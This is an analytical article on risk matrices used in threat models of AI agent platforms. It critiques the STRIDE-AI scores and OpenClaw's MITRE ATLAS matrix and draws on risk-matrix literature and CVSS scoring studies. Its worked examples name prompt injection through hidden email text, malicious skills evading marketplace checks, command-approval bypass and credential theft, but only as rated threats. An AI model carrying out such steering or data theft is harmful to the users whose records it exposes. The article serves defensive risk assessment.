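| Goal manipulation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge base poisoning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

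Goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning tie for first among the ten threats when the ranking uses only likelihood and impact, but they tie for last when it also includes exploitability. Including exploitability moves multi-agent exploitation, in which one agent sabotages others, from the bottom group to a tie for second.

A high P with a low E can be correct, since attackers might often try something difficult, or an agent's goals might drift without an attacker. But the study doesn't explain how its raters separated the two scores, so a reader can't tell whether the new order reflects real differences or double counting.

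The scores also do little to help set priorities. In an illustration of the method, Zambare and colleagues describe a score of 9 as a high priority. Since none of their ten threats scores below 9, all ten would be high priorities.

The researchers tested the top-ranked threat by replaying recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second, which noticeably delayed the agent's updates. The test shows that the attack works, but it doesn't support the high likelihood score, because they launched the attack themselves.

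A team can keep three factors if it gives each one a separate meaning, such as attempts per year for P and the share of those attempts that cause harm for E.

### Looking the level up in a table

NIST's guides to risk assessment combine likelihood and impact with a lookup table instead of a formula. With a table, assessors can rate a rare catastrophe High and a frequent minor problem Low, whereas multiplying the two ratings can give both the same score.

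Van hamme and colleagues use three tables, the last of which is a matrix of likelihood and impact. It gives the same numbers as multiplying scores from 1 to 3, so a rare threat with high impact gets the same rating as a likely threat with low impact. The matrix rates both Moderate, while STRIDE-AI rates both Low. A rare catastrophe can therefore be rated one level higher or lower depending on which published method the team picks.

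Their other two tables produce the likelihood. The first compares the attacker's capability with the required skill to give a "capability fit", which is High if the attacker has enough skill, Moderate if the attacker is one level short and Low if the attacker is two levels short. The second combines this fit with the chance of success against the existing controls.

| | Low chance of success | Moderate chance of success | High chance of success |
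|---|---|---|---|
| Low fit | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate fit | Low | Moderate | High |
| High fit | Moderate | High | High |

In four of the nine cells, the result is higher than the lower of the two inputs. That would be impossible if the inputs were probabilities of two events that must both happen. The table makes more sense as a rough judgement of how attractive a route is. As a result, an easy attack stays at Moderate even when a control gives it a low chance of success.

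### From single routes to a whole attack

An attack usually has several required steps, and an attacker can often complete a step in more than one way. Van hamme and colleagues call the required steps "objectives". For each objective, they take the highest likelihood among the alternative routes, because they expect an attacker to choose the easiest. They then take the lowest of these likelihoods for the whole attack, because it fails if any objective fails.

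An attacker who wants to steal customer records has two objectives, to steer the agent and to get the data out.

| Step | What the team considers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability fit of the email route | The customer has low capability, but writing the email takes little skill | High |
| 2. Chance of success | No control stops the hidden instructions | High |
| 3. Likelihood of the route | High fit and high chance of success | High |
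| 4. Steering the agent | Highest likelihood among the available routes | High |
| 5. Getting the data out | Highest among shell command, email, image and link | High |
| 6. Likelihood of the theft | Lower of steps 4 and 5 | High |
| 7. Risk | High likelihood and High impact | 9 out of 9, Very High |

The link is less likely to succeed than the image because the developer would have to click on it. This does not affect step 5, since the attacker can use the image instead.

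Accidents have no attacker, so the team has no attacker capability to rate. Van hamme and colleagues replace capability fit with the inherent likelihood of the event, such as the chance that the model writes a wrong command. They rate this likelihood as Moderate for the mistaken cancellation of bookings. No control reduces it, so the chance of success is High.

Their own table combines a Moderate and a High into a High, which would give the accident a score of 9. They instead treat the inherent likelihood as a ceiling, which keeps the result at Moderate and the score at 6. The ceiling is sensible, since a wrong command can't do harm more often than the model writes one. But another team following the written method would use the table and get a different level from the same ratings.

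### Testing the rule with probabilities

Replacing the levels with probabilities shows how inaccurate the rule can be. Suppose an attacker has five alternative routes, each with a 30% chance of success, and tries them all. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, but the rule gives 30%.

When an attack requires several steps, the rule instead overstates its likelihood. For example, two independent steps that each have a 50% chance of success will both succeed 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%.

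| | Result of the rule | Independent | Complete overlap | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five alternative routes at 30% | 30% | 83% | 30% | 100% |
| Two required steps at 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

"Complete overlap" means that the routes or steps always succeed or fail together. One weakness in the model might open all five routes at once, so the other four would add nothing and 30% would be correct. The 30% figure is also correct for an attacker who tries only one route. In every other case, taking the highest value understates the chance that some route works. Taking the lowest value overstates the chance that all the required steps work, unless the steps overlap as much as possible.

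The two errors don't reliably cancel out. If an attack needed two independent steps, and each step had five independent routes with a 30% chance of success, the true probability would be about 69%, but the rule would give 30%. If it needed five independent steps, each with a single route that had a 50% chance of success, the true probability would be about 3%, but the rule would give 50%.

Whether an error changes a rating depends on where the category boundaries fall. If Moderate covers 5% to 50%, the five routes should be High, but the rule makes them Moderate. The two-step attack is Moderate with or without the error.

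The rule can also hide progress. If a team closed four of the five routes, the attacker's chance would fall from 83% to 30%, but the rating would not change. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. They recommend also looking at all the feasible routes together, which they call the full attack surface, and describe this as a partial answer.

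A team with numerical estimates can avoid much of the problem by taking the chance that hidden text steers the agent through at least one route and multiplying it by the chance that a steered agent gets the data out. The steps don't need to be independent, because the second estimate assumes that the first step succeeded. A team with ratings of only Low, Moderate and High can't do this, so it should at least record how many routes share the highest rating.

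### An audit of OpenClaw's matrix

The community that maintains OpenClaw, the booking agent's software, publishes its own threat model. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft dated 4 February, groups 22 threats by the tactics in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue instead of by STRIDE class, and rates 13 of them in a matrix. In late November the official version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, was still a draft. It had updated descriptions of threats and controls but the same 13 ratings.

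The project publishes the ratings as a list. The table below arranges them by likelihood and impact. The risk level comes before each group of threats. A "skill" is an add-on that users download from OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub.

| | Medium impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | High: resource exhaustion. Medium: evading ClawHub's checks | High: indirect prompt injection | Critical: direct prompt injection, malicious skill |
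| Medium likelihood | None | High: bypassing command approval, token theft, data theft through web requests | Critical: credential harvesting. High: unauthorised commands |
| Low likelihood | None | Medium: intercepted pairing code, faked sender, poisoned skill update | None |

A risk matrix should give one risk level for each pair of likelihood and impact ratings, but two of the six pairs in use have two levels. Medium likelihood with Critical impact gives a Critical risk for credential harvesting but a High risk for unauthorised commands. High likelihood with Medium impact gives a High risk for resource exhaustion but a Medium risk for evading ClawHub's checks.

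OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* gives a rule that partly explains the first conflict. Medium likelihood with Critical impact is High, but "full system compromise" is Critical regardless of likelihood. A malicious skill that harvests credentials runs with the agent's own privileges, so someone might count it as full compromise. But an attacker who can run any command on the user's machine fits that description at least as well, and that threat has a lower rating in the matrix. Both threats would be Critical if the exception covered them and High if it didn't.

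The rule doesn't cover High likelihood with Medium impact, so it can't settle the second conflict. It also doesn't define the likelihood and impact levels.

These differences affect the order of work. The project gives Critical threats priority P0 (immediate), High threats P1 (short-term) and Medium threats P2 (medium-term). Credential harvesting is therefore P0 and unauthorised commands P1, although both threats have the same likelihood and impact ratings.

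Any team can run the same check on its own matrix by grouping threats that have the same pair of ratings and looking for groups with more than one risk level. An exception may be justified, but the team should write the reason beside it.

The nine threats outside the matrix also need checking. One is tool argument injection, where an attacker influences the values the agent passes to a tool. The February draft gives it a High residual risk, so it wasn't left out for being minor. Another is making the agent send sensitive data in a message, which is one way the booking platform's customer records could leak.

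The February draft also gives each threat a residual risk, and for three of the 13 it is higher than the matrix level. Unauthorised commands are High in the matrix, but their residual risk is Critical. OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* still rates the residual risk Critical because commands can run outside a sandbox if the user disables it. Controls shouldn't raise a risk, so the matrix levels can't be ratings of the same risks before controls. The two ratings may assume different settings, in which case the threat needs two rows.

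The matrix also doesn't reflect the project's newer controls. Since February the project has added code scanning and an AI review of new skills. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* now lists the residual risk of malicious skills as High, down from Critical, but the matrix still lists it as Critical.

### Threats that form a chain

OpenClaw's threat model also describes three attack chains. In the first, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, evades ClawHub's checks and harvests the user's credentials. The first and last steps are rated P0, but the middle one is rated P2.

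| Link in the chain | Likelihood | Impact | Level and priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a malicious skill | High | Critical | Critical, P0 |
| Evade ClawHub's checks | High | Medium | Medium, P2 |
| Harvest credentials | Medium | Critical | Critical, P0 |

The middle link ranks low because evading a check does little harm by itself. But the attack depends on that evasion whenever the checks would otherwise stop the skill. If the three links have an 80%, a 50% and a 60% chance of success, each assuming the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain has a 24% chance. Halving any one of the three cuts this to 12%, so better checks would help as much as an equally effective control on either P0 link.

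One argument for the lower priority is that isolating skills from the rest of the system would protect against more attacks than better checks on new skills, since a poisoned update to a popular skill also runs with the agent's privileges. The project also didn't set its priorities by the ranking alone. The first recommendation in the February draft was to finish adding VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, which addressed both publishing a malicious skill and evading the checks. By November the service was in place, and OpenClaw's *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* had lowered its residual risk rating for evasion from High to Medium.

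In the second chain, an attacker injects a prompt, bypasses the approval step for commands and runs commands on the user's machine. The entry for unauthorised commands already describes prompt injection combined with an approval bypass, so it covers the whole chain, while the other two entries cover parts of it. Treating the three entries as separate risks would count some of the same harm more than once.

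Direct prompt injection, the first step in this chain, is rated Critical, but the whole attack is rated only High. If direct prompt injection has a Critical impact because it can lead to unauthorised commands, its likelihood should be the likelihood of reaching that outcome, which OpenClaw rates as Medium. If the Critical impact comes from another harm, the entry should name that harm.

A clearer matrix would have one row for each complete attack, rate its impact by the final harm, and list the links beneath it as places for controls. The first chain would then have a Critical impact and, under the lowest-value rule, a Medium likelihood. OpenClaw's written rule rates that combination High, unless the project decides that stolen credentials amount to full system compromise.

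## Checking whether the matrix ranks threats correctly

A team can apply a matrix's rules consistently and still rank the wrong threat first. To check the ranking, the team needs a measure of risk that doesn't come from the matrix. The usual choice is expected loss, which is probability times loss. For an event that recurs, the average number of events replaces the probability. If one threat has a larger expected loss than another but a lower rating, the matrix has reversed them.

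### When expected loss is the wrong yardstick

A 1% chance of losing $100,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1,000. A large company with hundreds of such risks can reasonably treat the two as equal because its losses average out, but a solo developer who would go out of business after losing $50,000 can't.

Suppose this developer's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss and a 50% chance each year of causing a $3,000 loss. The expected annual losses are $1,000 and $1,500, so ranking by expected loss puts the smaller accident first. Over ten years, the smaller accident would cost about $15,000, spread across losses the business could afford. The larger one would have nearly a 10% chance of closing the business. A matrix that ranked the larger accident first would therefore suit the developer better, even though that accident has the lower expected loss.

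Irreversible harm raises a similar problem. A leaked medical record can't be made private again the way a wrong charge can be refunded. The dollar figure for a leak also tends to include the company's fines and legal costs but omit much of what its customers lose.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, objects more generally that probability and outcome don't determine how serious a risk is until the decision-maker states how much each outcome matters. In Wall's earthquake example, the same forecast of damage costs can be a significant or an insignificant risk, depending on which cost the decision-maker uses as the reference point. Wall models these preferences with prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose and gives losses two to five times the weight of gains. That model wouldn't protect the developer from ruin, though, because it treats a loss ten times as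 large as only about three to six times as bad.

A simpler approach is to handle ruinous losses separately. The team decides how large a loss the organisation could survive, reviews every threat that could cause a larger one, whatever its rating, and compares the other threats by expected loss. It can treat irreversible harm to customers the same way.

### Why multiplying the scores has no defined meaning

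A threat with a likelihood score of 4 is more likely than one with a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as likely, because the scores form an ordinal scale, which gives only order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as probability or weight, on which 4 is twice 2. Replacing "high" and "moderate" with numbers makes multiplying them look valid, even though multiplying the words would make no sense.

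Only the order of the levels matters, so any rising series of numbers would label them equally well. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) gives 0, 5, 37, 40 and 103 as a valid substitute for 1 to 5. But the choice of numbers can change which of two threats has the larger product of likelihood and impact. The table compares a rare catastrophe (lowest likelihood, highest impact) with an occasional moderate harm (second-lowest likelihood, middle impact).

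| Numbers for the five levels, mildest first | Rare catastrophe | Occasional moderate harm | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Occasional moderate harm |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Rare catastrophe |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (a low product is worse) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Rare catastrophe |

Some organisations use descending scores like those in the last row. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, who searched a database of oil-industry papers for those that promoted and demonstrated risk matrices. Five of the 30 papers they examined used descending scores.

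A third factor creates more room for disagreement. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) compares two imaginary biological weapons that score (3, 3, 6) and (4, 4, 4) on a scale from 1 to 6. When the scores are converted to words, the first weapon is medium, medium and high, so it ranks above the second, which is medium on all three factors. Adding the scores gives a tie at 12, but multiplying them gives 54 and 64, which ranks the second weapon higher. The three-factor formula of Zambare and colleagues has the same weakness.

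Adding scores has a defined meaning when every level of likelihood and impact covers a tenfold range. One step up on either scale then multiplies the expected loss by about ten, and the sum of the scores gives the total number of steps. Each cell spans a hundredfold range of expected loss, so the ranking of two threats can be wrong if their sums differ by one, but not if they differ by two or more. A team that wants to calculate with scores should therefore build its scales this way and add the scores.

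### Range compression and rank reversal

Range compression occurs when very different risks receive the same rating because they fall in the same category. Suppose the risk matrix for an agent platform defines likelihood level 3 as a yearly probability of 5% to 25%, and impact level 4 as a loss of $1 million to $10 million. A threat with likelihood 3 and impact 4 scores 12, whether its expected yearly loss is $50,000 (5% of $1 million) or $2.5 million (25% of $10 million).

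The same categories can also cause rank reversal, where a smaller risk gets a higher rating than a larger one. The threats below are invented, and the levels follow the STRIDE-AI cut-offs.

| Threat | Yearly probability | Loss | Score and level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Theft of customer data | 24% | $9 million | 3 × 4 = 12, High | $2,160,000 |
| B. Mistaken refunds | 26% | $1.1 million | 4 × 4 = 16, High | $286,000 |
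| C. Takeover of an administrator's account | 4% | $9 million | 2 × 4 = 8, Medium | $360,000 |

The refunds have the highest score but the smallest expected loss. The expected loss from the data theft is more than seven times as large, but the theft scores four points less. The takeover also has a larger expected loss than the refunds, yet it is even rated at a lower risk level.

The data theft is near the top of both its categories, while the refunds are near the bottom of both of theirs. Their scores differ by four points only because a category boundary lies between 24% and 26%. If the company moved the boundary to 20%, both threats would score 16, and if it moved it to 30%, both would score 12. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel tested this kind of sensitivity by varying a multiplier that set the width of the categories. JPT reports that the ranking changed with the multiplier except where consequence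 scores ascended, and that small changes in the ranges could cause large changes in priority. A team can guard against this by writing its estimates beside the scores and recalculating the score of any threat close to a boundary.

Categories with no upper limit compress risks the most. JPT describes a matrix whose top category begins at $20 million, so a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss would fall in the same category.

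A frequency scale can have the same fault. Krisper repeats an example about two fuel leaks from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under the American military standard MIL-STD-882C, both would arguably count as "frequent", the top category. An ounce is a negligible spill, so the first leak is a Medium risk, while ten pounds is marginal or critical, so the second is High. But the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

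An agent that leaked a different customer's record five times an hour would expose 840 records a week, more than five times as many as an agent that leaked 160 records once a week. A team that rated impact per event would still give the first agent the lower impact rating. It can avoid this error by rating the total harm over the period that its likelihood scale uses.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

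Cox proposed three conditions for a matrix whose levels are meant to reflect probability multiplied by impact. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them and sketches the proofs.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak consistency | Every risk in the top level is larger than every risk in the bottom level |
| Betweenness | A small rise in likelihood and impact can't move a threat straight from the bottom level to the top |
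| Consistent colouring | Equal risks have equal levels, at least at the top and bottom |

No matrix can give equal risks equal levels everywhere. Threats of equal risk lie along a curve, since a lower likelihood can make up for a higher impact, but the borders between cells are straight, so the curves cut through cells. Cox therefore required consistent colouring only for the top and bottom levels and allowed exceptions in between.

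These conditions leave a designer little choice in how to rate the cells. In a matrix where both scales run from 0 to 1 and each cell is 0.2 wide, a threat with a likelihood of 0.15 and an impact of 0.15 is in the bottom-left cell and has a risk of 0.0225. A threat with a likelihood of 0.01 and an impact of 0.9 is in the bottom-right cell and has a risk of 0.009. If the bottom-right cell belonged to the top level, the smaller risk would get the top rating and the larger one the bottom rating.

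The same problem would arise anywhere in the bottom row or the left column, because all those cells include risks close to zero. Cox proved that these cells must all have the lowest level, and that no cell in the next row or column can have the highest level. It also follows that a matrix needs at least three levels. With three levels and equal-width categories, a three-by-three matrix has only one allowed arrangement, in which the top-right cell is High, the left column and bottom row are Low, and the other three cells are Medium.

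Many published matrices break the rule about the bottom row. Pickering (2010), in *Risk matrices*, gives the example of a matrix that rates some rare events High. Two threats fall in its bottom row. The first has a likelihood of 0.1 and an impact of 0.5, so its risk is 0.05. The second has a likelihood of 0.05 and an impact of 0.65, so its risk is about 0.03. The matrix rates the first Medium and the second High, although the second has the lower risk.

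Designers may reasonably break the rule to draw attention to rare catastrophes. But a bottom row that starts at zero puts a meteorite strike in the same category as a 0.5% chance of losing the whole customer database. A team can add a row for events too improbable to act on, such as those with a probability below one in a million a year, and then give the row above it higher ratings for severe harm.

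Cox also estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. Pickering reproduces a calculation by Cox for a five-by-five matrix with 3 cells in the top level and 17 in the bottom level:

3/25 × 17/25 = 0.082

The estimate is the chance that the first threat drawn is in the top level and the second is in the bottom level. Including pairs drawn in the opposite order doubles it to about 16%. Both figures count only the pairs whose order the levels guarantee. A matrix will often rank threats in neighbouring levels correctly too, but the levels alone can't guarantee that order. So the estimate doesn't mean that a matrix gets 90% of comparisons wrong.

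### Testing the STRIDE-AI grid

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz define the STRIDE-AI scales in words, so testing their grid requires assuming numbers for the levels. The simplest assumption is that both scales run from 0 to 1 and each level covers a fifth of the range. The cell for likelihood L and impact I then contains risks from (L − 1) × (I − 1)/25 to L × I/25.

| Level | Cells | Smallest risk | Largest risk |
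|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 7 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| High | 5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Critical | 3 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Threats rated Low have a risk of at most 0.20 and those rated Critical have a risk of at least 0.48, so the grid meets the condition of weak consistency. The risk ranges for Low and High don't overlap either, nor do those for Medium and Critical, but the ranges for neighbouring levels do. For example, a threat with a likelihood and impact of 0.59 each is rated Medium, with a risk of about 0.35, while one with a likelihood of 0.41 and an impact of 0.61 is rated High, with a risk of about 0.25.

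The grid comes close to meeting Cox's conditions. Merging its Low and Medium levels produces one of the two arrangements that Krisper says are possible for a five-by-five matrix with three levels. Keeping them separate makes the grid more informative. If threats were spread evenly over it, the levels would guarantee the order of about 32% of pairs, twice as many as with three levels. Another 29% of pairs would tie, and the remaining 38% would fall in neighbouring levels, where their order isn't guaranteed.

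These results assume that categories have equal widths, which real categories rarely do. Suppose the company in the earlier example uses the same grid, with likelihood level 1 for anything below 1% a year, likelihood level 5 for anything above 60%, and impact level 5 for any loss above $10 million. A 0.5% chance of losing $200 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is Low. A 65% chance of losing $1.2 million scores 5 × 4 = 20, which is Critical. Yet the Low threat has the larger expected loss, $1 million compared with $780,000, and is also more likely to ruin the company.

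The company can check for this fault in a few minutes by multiplying the highest probability by the highest loss for each Low cell, and the lowest probability by the lowest loss for each Critical cell. Every Low result should be smaller than every Critical result. A Low cell whose loss category has no upper limit always fails, so the company needs either an upper limit on that category or a separate rule for losses above it.

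### When severe threats are rare and mild ones common

Cox's most serious criticism, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, is that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood falls as impact rises, although they can be very useful when the two rise together.

A two-by-two matrix shows how this happens. Both scales run from 0 to 1, with a boundary at 0.5. A threat is High if both values are at least 0.5, Low if both are below 0.5, and Medium otherwise. Suppose that every threat follows the rule

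probability = 0.75 − impact

The risk is then impact × (0.75 − impact). A threat is Low only if its impact and probability are both below 0.5, so its impact must be between 0.25 and 0.5. The risk is 0.125 at both ends of that range and rises to about 0.141 in the middle, so every Low threat has a risk above 0.125. All the other threats are Medium and have a risk of 0.125 or less.

| Impact | Probability | Risk | Level |
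|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every threat this matrix rates Medium is a smaller risk than every threat it rates Low. A team that used the matrix to choose between a Medium and a Low threat would therefore always pick the smaller risk, while choosing at random would pick the larger one half the time.

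A finer grid removes most of the error. On the equal-width STRIDE-AI grid, threats that follow the same rule are correctly rated Low when their impact is below 0.2 or above 0.55, because their risks are no more than 0.11. Most of the others are rated Medium and have risks between 0.11 and 0.14. The exceptions are threats with an impact between 0.35 and 0.4, which have the largest risks but are wrongly rated Low. If the threats were spread evenly along the line, eight out of nine comparisons between a Low and a Medium threat would be correct. The complete reversal therefore occurs only when the matrix is coarse and the correlation is negative.

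Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on infections from blood transfusions. They took the frequencies of 12 infectious hazards from public health reports and assigned severities by judgement, in powers of ten. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the levels did not reverse the order of the observed risks. Epstein-Barr virus, rated Medium, had a calculated risk of 90, higher than every infection rated Low. However, range compression was severe, with risks rated Low varying a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3.

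Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal, in which the matrix rates a smaller risk above a larger one, only after fitting a curve to the data and generating four extra points from it. Two of these points were rated Medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated Low. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but limited in practice for these data, and advised against abandoning matrices.

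Agent threats may or may not show a negative correlation between likelihood and severity. Small failures, such as a misread date, are common, while an accident that wipes a database should be rare. Vatanpour and colleagues also note that risk management creates this correlation, because organisations work hardest to make severe events rare. Ratings made after controls are applied are therefore more likely to show it than ratings made before.

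Attacks often don't follow the pattern of more likely threats doing less damage. Hidden text in an email, for example, can be both easy to send and very damaging, as in the STRIDE-AI case study. The 13 threats in OpenClaw's matrix show no overall correlation between likelihood and impact. Of the 36 pairs of threats that differ in both ratings, the more likely threat has the higher impact in half and the lower impact in the rest. But almost all of the 13 threats are attacks, and adding everyday mistakes would make the correlation more negative.

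Any team can count its own pairs of threats this way. If the more likely threat in a pair usually has the lower impact, the team should compare expected losses before relying on the matrix's levels.

### Which faults belong to the matrix

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, arranged by the stage of the assessment at which they arise.

| Stage | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the factors | 4 | Missing factors, correlated factors |
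| Rating each factor | 8 | Range compression, vague categories, lost uncertainty |
| Combining the ratings | 4 | Undefined arithmetic, ignored correlations |
| Ranking the results | 6 | Arbitrary thresholds, ties, rank reversal |
| Making decisions | 2 | A false impression of benefit, late feedback |

Krisper argues for replacing matrices with estimates in real units, but acknowledges that some of these problems would remain. Missing factors are hard to detect with any method. Feedback is slow when years pass between an assessment and the event, and a team that works in dollars still has to choose how much risk it will tolerate. Calculating in dollars does solve the arithmetic and compression problems. It also lets a team carry its uncertainty through to the result, for instance by reporting a 12% to 72% chance of a theft instead of having to choose one level in a matrix.

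Critics disagree about whether better design can repair a matrix. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis in petroleum engineering, argues that the problems are inherent in the structure and cannot be overcome. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), which covers matrices used to choose weather warning levels, shows that at least one fault can be repaired.

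Taggart and Wilke describe a weather-warning matrix that issues no warning for probabilities below 10%. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather. It triggers no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate weather is 27%. Another forecast gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse, yet it triggers a warning. The matrix ranks these forecasts wrongly because it treats the severity categories as separate. Taggart and Wilke replace the categories with "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", estimate a probability for each, and use the highest warning level that results.

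A team could do the same with the theft of customer records by estimating the chance of losing more than 10, more than 100 and more than 1,000. It would also not have to choose between a typical and a worst-case impact. Taggart and Wilke also provide a way to score the forecasts against what later happens. Weather services have enough outcomes for that, but a small agent platform may have no thefts for years. It would have to score its estimates on more frequent events, such as successful test attacks.

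### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends the matrix as a practical aid that can prompt discussion, keep a workshop on track, direct attention to the most serious risks and present a lot of information in a small space. He argues that critics expect too much precision, because a risk in the top ten needs attention whether it is third or fourth. He thinks most of the flaws matter only when a team uses the matrix alone. Talbot also promotes software that builds risk matrices, so he has an interest in defending them.

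Talbot (2023) later objected in *Yet another article about risk matrices* that the critics choose badly designed matrices and vaguely worded risks, and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix. Cox concluded that matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments" and, as Talbot points out, never called for abolishing them.

The objection to the two-by-two example is sound, since most of the reversal disappears on a five-by-five grid. The point about third and fourth place is also fair when the risks are close. But it doesn't excuse ranking data theft below refunds, which had less than a seventh of its expected loss, or rating one threat Low when it was larger than a Critical one. A matrix with those faults fails even at the coarse sorting that Talbot recommends it for.

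Talbot also accepts that scores show only order, but says that adding or multiplying them leads to the same priorities in practice. However, the two rules can rank a rare catastrophe and an occasional moderate harm in opposite orders. By 2023 he was warning that multiplying likelihood by impact sets matrices up to fail. He has also published a demonstration of range compression, in which five invented risks are all rated Medium. One of them, a 50% chance of losing $1 million, has an expected loss of $500,000.

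Talbot replies that the matrix isn't supposed to allocate resources, because a separate evaluation should follow. That defence applies only to teams that carry out the evaluation, not to those that turn the matrix's levels directly into deadlines, as OpenClaw does when it makes every Critical threat an immediate priority.

He also claims that no tool can consistently compare more than a small fraction of random pairs correctly. This is plausible when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but then the matrix has no reliable inputs either. When a team does have estimates, as Pickering notes, it can multiply them to rank the threats and doesn't need a matrix. This also works with rough ranges. If a team can put a threat's probability between 5% and 25% and its loss between $1 million and $10 million, it can report an expected loss of $50,000 to $2.5 million, which shows the uncertainty that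 a score of 12 would hide.

Neither critics nor defenders of risk matrices have much evidence about whether matrices improve decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that they do. Talbot cites the many successful organisations that use matrices, but those organisations might have done as well or better without them. Critics have proved that matrices can misrank risks, and have shown it with constructed examples. Nobody has measured how often this happens in threat models of agent platforms, where most teams record only the levels, without probabilities or losses to check them against.

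## Checking whether people give and read ratings alike

One person assigns a threat's risk level, and someone else reads it and decides what to do. Even when the matrix is sound, a threat can be misplaced if another rater would have chosen a different level or if the reader misunderstands the level.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that STRIDE-AI's scores rely heavily on analysts' judgement, and they leave a study with several assessors to future work. A small disagreement could change their results. They rated the email attack in their case study Critical, but a likelihood of 3 instead of 4 would have made it High.

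### How often security professionals agree

Most of the evidence comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity level. CVSS measures severity, not risk, so it provides only indirect evidence about risk matrices. But its questions are narrower than "how likely is this?", so raters might agree on them more easily.

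In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four security issues each. The table shows their answers to three of the questions. Cross-site scripting is an attack that runs a malicious script in a visitor's browser. In the stored kind, the script is saved on the website, while in the reflected kind, the victim has to click a malicious link.

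| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over a network? | Image flaw in Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | Local, about 30% |
| Does the attack come over a network? | Document flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | Network, about 40% |
| Does the victim have to do something? | Reflected cross-site scripting | Yes, 76% | No, 24% |
| Does the victim have to do something? | Stored cross-site scripting | Yes, 58% | No, 42% |
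| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Each of five flaws | No, about 60% | Yes, about 40% |

One participant said asking ten people the last question would get "10 coin tosses". Wunder and colleagues chose these three questions because experts had called them difficult, so the table probably overstates disagreement across CVSS as a whole.

Changing the answer to one question can change a flaw's score. The official scores for the Acrobat and Chrome flaws are 7.8 and 8.8, and their answers differ only on the network question. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of bug bounty reports, gives an example of a report that did not state who calls the vulnerable function. Readers could reasonably answer the network question either way, and their choice moves the score by up to 1.4 points. Some disagreements therefore come from a missing fact, and more careful judgement won't settle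 them.

The same person can also rate an issue differently at different times. Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original issues, and 68% of these participants changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) had a different level. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not simply become more cautious.

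Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how accurately people answered. Those who used the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read it. When asked what the "availability" question covers, 57% gave an answer that contradicts the documentation. One participant wanted a low score and chose an attack that needs physical access to get it. A reader can sometimes detect a score chosen in advance by checking whether each part of the rating fits the written description of the threat.

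Wunder and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 participants rated vulnerabilities. In 38% of the ratings, the severity level differed from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database.

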